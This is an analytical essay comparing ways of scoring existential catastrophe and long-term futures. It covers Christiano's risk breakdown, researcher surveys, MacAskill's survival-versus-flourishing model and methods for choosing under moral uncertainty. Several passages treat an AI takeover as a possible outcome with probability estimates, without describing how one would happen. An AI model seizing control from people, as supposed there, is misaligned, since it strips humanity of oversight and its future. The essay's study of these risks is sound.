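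In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published estimates that separate death from other kinds of loss. He put the chance that humanity will irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 46 percent, made up of three parts:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
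| Other irreversible damage, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and expects most people to die in only about half of those cases, or 11 percentage points. Adding 9 points for other causes gives a 20 percent chance that most people die. In the other 26 points, more than half of the 46-point total, most people survive but humanity's prospects are permanently worse, so a scale based on deaths would miss these futures.

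Christiano warned against reading much into the exact figures. He said they had "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent another. The breakdown is more informative than the total. He also thought a future under AI rule might not be terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average, so the 22 percent can't be scored as zero, as if humanity had died out.

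### Two peaks or a spread

Many people who worry about AI have a simpler picture, in which a powerful AI system either has the right goals and creates something like utopia, or has the wrong ones and kills everyone. A graph of the future's possible value would then have nearly all the probability in two peaks, at 0 and at 1. Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk works best in this situation.

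*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, an undated personal essay, spreads the probability much more evenly. Its author expects AI to improve gradually, so that weaker systems will have changed society, and probably made it more resilient, before any system could seize control. AI might also be superhuman at mathematics and science but not at everything else, and people may find it easier to trade with AI systems than the simple picture assumes. Each of these makes a compromise between many groups more likely than a single winner.

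The essay also casts doubt on the upper peak. It argues that getting AI to do what people want may be relatively easy, but that people are unlikely to use it for anything as ambitious as working out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The future would then avoid disaster but fall far short of the best possible one.

These are reasons to expect varied futures, but they don't establish that the futures' scores will be spread out, because that depends on the moral view. Take an invented forecast with four outcomes, scored with figures from earlier sections:

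| Outcome | Chance | Score on a linear view | Score on a bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent stagnation | 20% | Almost 0 | 0.15 |
| Common-sense utopia | 40% | Almost 0 | 0.8 |
| Best feasible future | 20% | 1 | 1 |

On the linear view, the forecast has two peaks, with 80 percent of the probability at or near 0 and 20 percent at 1, and its expected value is 0.20. On the bounded view, the same forecast is spread across the scale, and its expected value is 0.55. Two people who agree on how likely each outcome is could therefore disagree about whether the forecast has two peaks.

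AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave, on average, 68 percent of the probability to the three grades between extremely good and extremely bad. An average alone can't show whether individuals had mixed expectations, because a group split evenly between people certain of an extremely good outcome and people certain of an extremely bad one would have the same average as a group in which everyone thought both equally likely. But the individual answers were also mixed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

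Forecasts for the next few decades are also fairly moderate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected large gains in health and the economy but almost no change in life satisfaction by 2040, however fast AI advances. Some thought the new wealth wouldn't reach most people, or that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

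A moderate outcome in 2040 is compatible with either shape in the long run, since a society could look ordinary for decades before something irreversible happened. The Delphi study can't show which shape is right either, because its scale has no levels for good outcomes and it covers only five years. Respondents to these surveys were not asked how likely the future is to reach each share of the best achievable value, and drawing the graph requires those estimates.

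### Opinions without an analysis

Some AI researchers doubt that such surveys are very useful. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he didn't think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

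The survey's data support Dietterich. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that the effects of wording are a reason for caution. They cite an experiment by other researchers in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

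A weaker objection came from Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who suggested that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, leaving a more junior sample. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but 59 percent of those who did gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences. This is harder to answer, because people who study present-day harms might rate the outcomes differently.

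Grace's defence is that it matters whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should cover the question. That is a fair reason to report the figures as opinions, but not to use them in a calculation as if they were measurements.

The criticism applies only partly to the Delphi study. Its experts could write down their reasons, read other people's and reconsider, and many named specific mechanisms. But they didn't have to build their estimates from a chain of events, so a reader who disagrees with the 18 percent for power centralisation can't tell which step to dispute. Christiano's estimates are rougher but easier to revise. Someone who thinks 9 percent is too high for deaths from war and other causes can halve it, leave the rest alone, and get a total of 41.5 percent.

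## How the choice of scale changes what to do

Suppose a donor can fund only one of two projects. One would slightly reduce the chance of human extinction, and the other would slightly reduce the chance that a few thousand people end up owning nearly everything forever. If the donor rates catastrophes by deaths, they will choose the extinction project, because the unequal world need not kill anyone. If they rate them by the share of humanity's possible future that is lost, they could choose either, depending on how likely humanity is to survive and how good its future would probably be.

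Bostrom's rule of thumb for such choices, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against following only this rule. MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as making survival more likely.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill splits the value of the future into two numbers. S ("Surviving") is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. F ("Flourishing") is the average value of the future if it does, on the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1.

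expected value = S × F

In his illustration, S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, so the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would produce the same 0.02 gain as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

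Nobody is likely to solve either problem completely. For small changes the ratio falls to 8, because one extra percentage point of F adds 0.008 and one extra point of S adds 0.001.

The ratio for complete solutions is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), which varies greatly with S and F. The first four rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last three are additional examples.

| Chance of survival | Average value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
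|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

One objection is that humanity's chances may be much worse than 80 percent. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary of his case, MacAskill cites estimates of 1 and 4 percent for the risk of extinction and Ord's 16 percent for all existential risk this century. He concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

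The argument still holds under moderate pessimism, because the ratio stays above 1 as long as S is larger than F. It fails for people who expect AI to destroy nearly everything of value unless researchers learn to control it, and to create a nearly ideal world if they do. In the last row, which represents that outlook, survival matters 36 times as much as flourishing.

F also depends on a moral view. Someone who scores common-sense utopia at 0.8, and expects survivors to build something like it, should put F at 80 percent. If the chance of survival is also 80 percent, the two problems are equally large.

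### Where survival ends

The boundary between the two numbers is less clear than it looks. In a supplement to the essays, MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as not surviving if something happens by 2100 that nearly guarantees a future with a value within 0.001 of zero. By this definition, a takeover by an AI with worthless goals counts as not surviving, even if the AI keeps some humans alive. But on a linear view, a permanent common-sense utopia also counts as not surviving, because its value would be that close to zero.

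One possible forecast gives a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 72 percent chance of common-sense utopia and an 8 percent chance of a best feasible future, with whichever outcome occurs being permanent by 2100. On a linear view, the forecast's expected value is 0.08. If common-sense utopia counts as survival, S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, as in MacAskill's illustration. Under the supplement's definition, S is 8 percent and F is 100 percent, so all the room for improvement is in survival.

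MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that their boundary can be unintuitive, because some AI takeovers and coups fall on each side of it. Comparing specific changes is safer, because the results don't depend on how survival is defined. In this forecast, preventing extinction adds 0.02 if the people saved then face the same odds as everyone else, while turning common-sense utopia into a best feasible future adds 0.72.

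Participants in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, an online event in March 2025, ran into the same difficulty when they debated whether extra effort should go towards preventing extinction or improving the futures in which "we" survive. Riche pointed out that working on AI governance and alignment was one of the best ways to improve those futures, as the debate defined them. Under the approach in MacAskill's essay, much of that work would count as protecting survival.

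Multiplying S by F also assumes that worlds rescued from catastrophe are as good as other worlds. MacAskill and Trammell doubt this, because a world that needs rescuing is probably in trouble in other ways. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and an F of 1 percent. The averages are still a 20 percent risk and an F of 10 percent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected value of the rescued future is therefore 1.9 percent, and removing all the risk adds 0.0038 instead of 0.02.

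The correlation could run the other way. If today's hardware can in principle do far more than it does now, an AI takeover is more likely, but a good future could also contain more value. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is stronger but accept that others could disagree.

### Whether anyone can improve the future

A large problem isn't worth working on if nobody can do anything about it. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing deserves higher priority than survival.

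A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on controlling AI. But rules on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of galaxies would need governments to agree, and many voters might have selfish reasons to oppose them. Early work on such rules could also become irrelevant, because AI may transform society before the decisions are made, and AI systems may do most of the later research. New fields take years to develop, so MacAskill and Trammell, writing in August 2025, considered this work more promising if human-level AI was at least three years away.

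Riche quotes a contributor to the debate who argued that the long-term future is so complex, and evidence about it so scarce, that people will struggle to find anything that reliably improves it. The contributor thought it was much clearer how to prevent a pandemic.

MacAskill and Trammell reply that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, when there were few places to work or donate, until research and new organisations changed that. They suggest starting with small versions of the problems, such as choosing values for current AI systems or writing rules for asteroid mining that might set precedents for settling other stars.

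They also think flourishing is more neglected than survival. Most people want to live, so governments will probably spend more on survival as the dangers become clearer. By their estimate, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points. Few people care nearly as much whether their distant descendants make a subtle moral mistake.

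MacAskill and Trammell roughly estimate that the problem of poor futures is 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these figures imply that extra work on flourishing is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on survival. They claim only that it is "at least in the same ballpark". Their caution seems right, because their lowest estimate of the relative size of the problem is 1.9, which would reduce the range to about 0.2 to 19 times.

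In the discussion of MacAskill's summary, one reader thought work on flourishing was the safer choice, since survival is good only if the future is good. Flourishing is good by definition, but, as others replied, particular attempts to achieve it can easily backfire. Giving digital minds full rights, for example, could leave humans without power.

### Gambles and viatopia

Aiming for the best possible future could also encourage people to take terrible risks. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total wellbeing, might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AI systems. This worry has some basis, because if common-sense utopia scores almost nothing, a person who cares only about expected value will risk it for even a small chance of eutopia.

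One reply is that expected value doesn't settle what people may do. MacAskill says he is writing about which outcomes are good, and doesn't claim that people should always produce the best outcome by any means. He accepts that people have special obligations to those alive today, which generally favour protecting survival.

His other reply is that people shouldn't aim for a particular ideal society, because they know almost nothing about what the best futures would be like. He thinks they should aim instead for a "viatopia", which Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes as a stage on the way to a near-best future. People in a viatopia may not know what that future would look like, but their society is well placed to reach it, just as a teenager can benefit from a good education before choosing a career.

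A viatopia would probably be rich, scientifically advanced and able to avoid war, with very little risk of catastrophe. People would keep many possible futures open, reflect on their values and make major decisions through careful debate. One proposal for a viatopia is the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity works out what a good future would be. In practice, governments could avoid permanent commitments. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that would require governments to reauthorise treaties on digital minds and space resources.

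Forethought contrasts this approach with utopianism, which has a poor record, and with "protopianism", the idea that people should solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Protopianism gives little guidance when many large problems arrive together. For instance, people can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, is more willing to use the word "utopia". He argues that avoiding an apocalypse is not enough, and proposes a "pragmatic utopianism" based on humility and hope. He shares Forethought's concern about the harm that confident visions of an ideal society did in the twentieth century.

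Viatopia has its own difficulties. One reader of Forethought's essay objected that people who can't agree on anything important are unlikely to agree on how to hold the necessary discussion. Another worried that a viatopia would eventually commit itself to a vision that only seemed excellent, and suggested keeping society's options open forever. Openness is also in tension with stability. A viatopia needs institutions that nobody can easily overthrow, but if people design them badly, that stability could make the mistake permanent.

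### A cautious plan and an ambitious one

A viatopia postpones the choice between moral views, but people sometimes have to act before they know which view is right. *No Easy Eutopia* uses two options to illustrate the problem.

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious plan | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The essay considers three moral views. The scores below treat eutopia as worth 1, extinction as 0, and dystopia as the worst feasible future.

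| | No limit on good or bad | Limits on both | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dystopia | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Cautious plan | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

On the view without limits, the cautious plan scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.05, because common-sense utopia adds almost nothing. The ambitious plan scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Even a plan with a 6 percent chance of eutopia and a 94 percent chance of extinction would score higher than the cautious one, the kind of gamble that worries Hendrycks.

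If the scale limits both how good and how bad an outcome can be, the cautious plan scores higher than the ambitious one, 0.77 to 0.6, with common-sense utopia contributing 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the cautious plan's score. If the scale limits only how good an outcome can be, the ambitious plan's 10 percent chance of dystopia lowers its score by 1,000 points, far more than eutopia could add.

These scores also reveal a problem with Forethought's precise definition of viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. On the view without limits, a society facing the ambitious plan's odds would qualify, despite a 30 percent chance of extinction or dystopia, but one facing the cautious plan's odds would not. Forethought's alternative definition, for people who don't think value can be measured this way, requires a very high chance of a near-best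 outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. That definition would exclude both plans and fits the idea of viatopia better.

### Finding a common unit

Someone equally confident in all three views might average the scores. The cautious plan then gets 0.53 and the ambitious plan gets −333, far worse than extinction.

That average has no clear meaning unless a point of value is worth the same on every view. Each view's scores are on an interval scale, so multiplying them all by 10,000 leaves that view's judgements unchanged but gives it 10,000 times as much influence on the average. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) compares this to adding one theory's "utils" to another's "micro-utils". The theory with the smaller unit gets undue weight because its numbers are larger.

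To compare the views in a common unit, people have to assume that the views agree about the size of some difference in value. The simple average assumes that they agree about the difference between extinction and a best feasible future. People could instead assume agreement about the difference between the worst feasible future and extinction, or between the worst and best feasible futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* also lists a method that uses two fixed outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe. Here, the two outcomes can be extinction and common-sense utopia.

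*No Easy Eutopia* describes another method that compares the views in pairs. Badness can grow indefinitely on both the view without limits and the view that limits only good, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. Its score is −1 on the view without limits and −10,000 on the view that limits only good, so every score on the view without limits has to be multiplied by 10,000. Good futures plausibly have the same value on the two views that limit good, so the scores on those views stay the same.

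The table shows the average scores by each method. Scores in different rows use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| What the views agree on | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | 0.53 | −333 | Cautious |
| Worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Ambitious |
| Worst future to best future | 0.14 | 0.17 | Ambitious |
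| Extinction to common-sense utopia | 134 | 1,267 | Ambitious |
| Pairs of views | 167 | 1,667 | Ambitious |

Changing the unit from the extinction-to-best gap to the worst-to-extinction gap alone reverses the ranking, even though the probabilities and each view's judgements are the same in every row. The change divides the scores on the view that limits only good by 10,000. The ambitious plan's score on that view goes from −999.3 to about −0.1, which its scores on the other two views easily outweigh.

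Another method, variance normalisation, rescales the scores so that their typical spread is the same on every view. The result depends on how likely each outcome was beforehand. If all four outcomes were equally likely, the ambitious plan wins by 0.46 to 0.35. If dystopia had a one-in-1,000 chance and the other three outcomes were equally likely, the cautious plan wins by 0.63 to −0.17, because the third view's scores are less spread out when dystopia is unlikely, so normalisation shrinks them less. Moorhouse and MacAskill found the cautious plan slightly ahead under their own assumptions.

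They think variance and pairwise comparison are the most plausible approaches. They reject methods based on the best or worst feasible future because those methods depend too heavily on the size of the universe. But the two approaches they prefer give different answers about which plan is better, so this argument doesn't settle the choice.

A common unit can also let one view decide everything. In the simple average, the view that limits only good outweighs the other two, and in the pairwise method the view without limits does. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises averaging for this reason and proposes methods that prevent the theory with the highest stakes from dominating. Some theories may have no common unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of utilitarianism and deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. It suggests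 first averaging the theories that share a unit, then dealing with the rest separately.

Voting needs no unit, because it uses only the ranking of the plans under each view. The cautious plan ranks higher under two of the three views, so it wins if they have equal weight. But a vote ignores how much better one plan is than the other under each view. If someone's confidence in the view without limits rose to 51 percent, the ambitious plan would win even though its score under another view is −999.3.

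People can improve the plans without settling any of this. On all three views, dystopia is worse than extinction and common-sense utopia is worse than eutopia. Reducing the ambitious plan's chance of dystopia, or raising the cautious plan's chance of eutopia at the expense of common-sense utopia, would therefore improve that plan on every view and in any unit. If the ambitious plan's chance of dystopia fell below about one in 20,000, with extinction making up the difference, it would score higher than the cautious plan even on the simple average that now puts it at −333.
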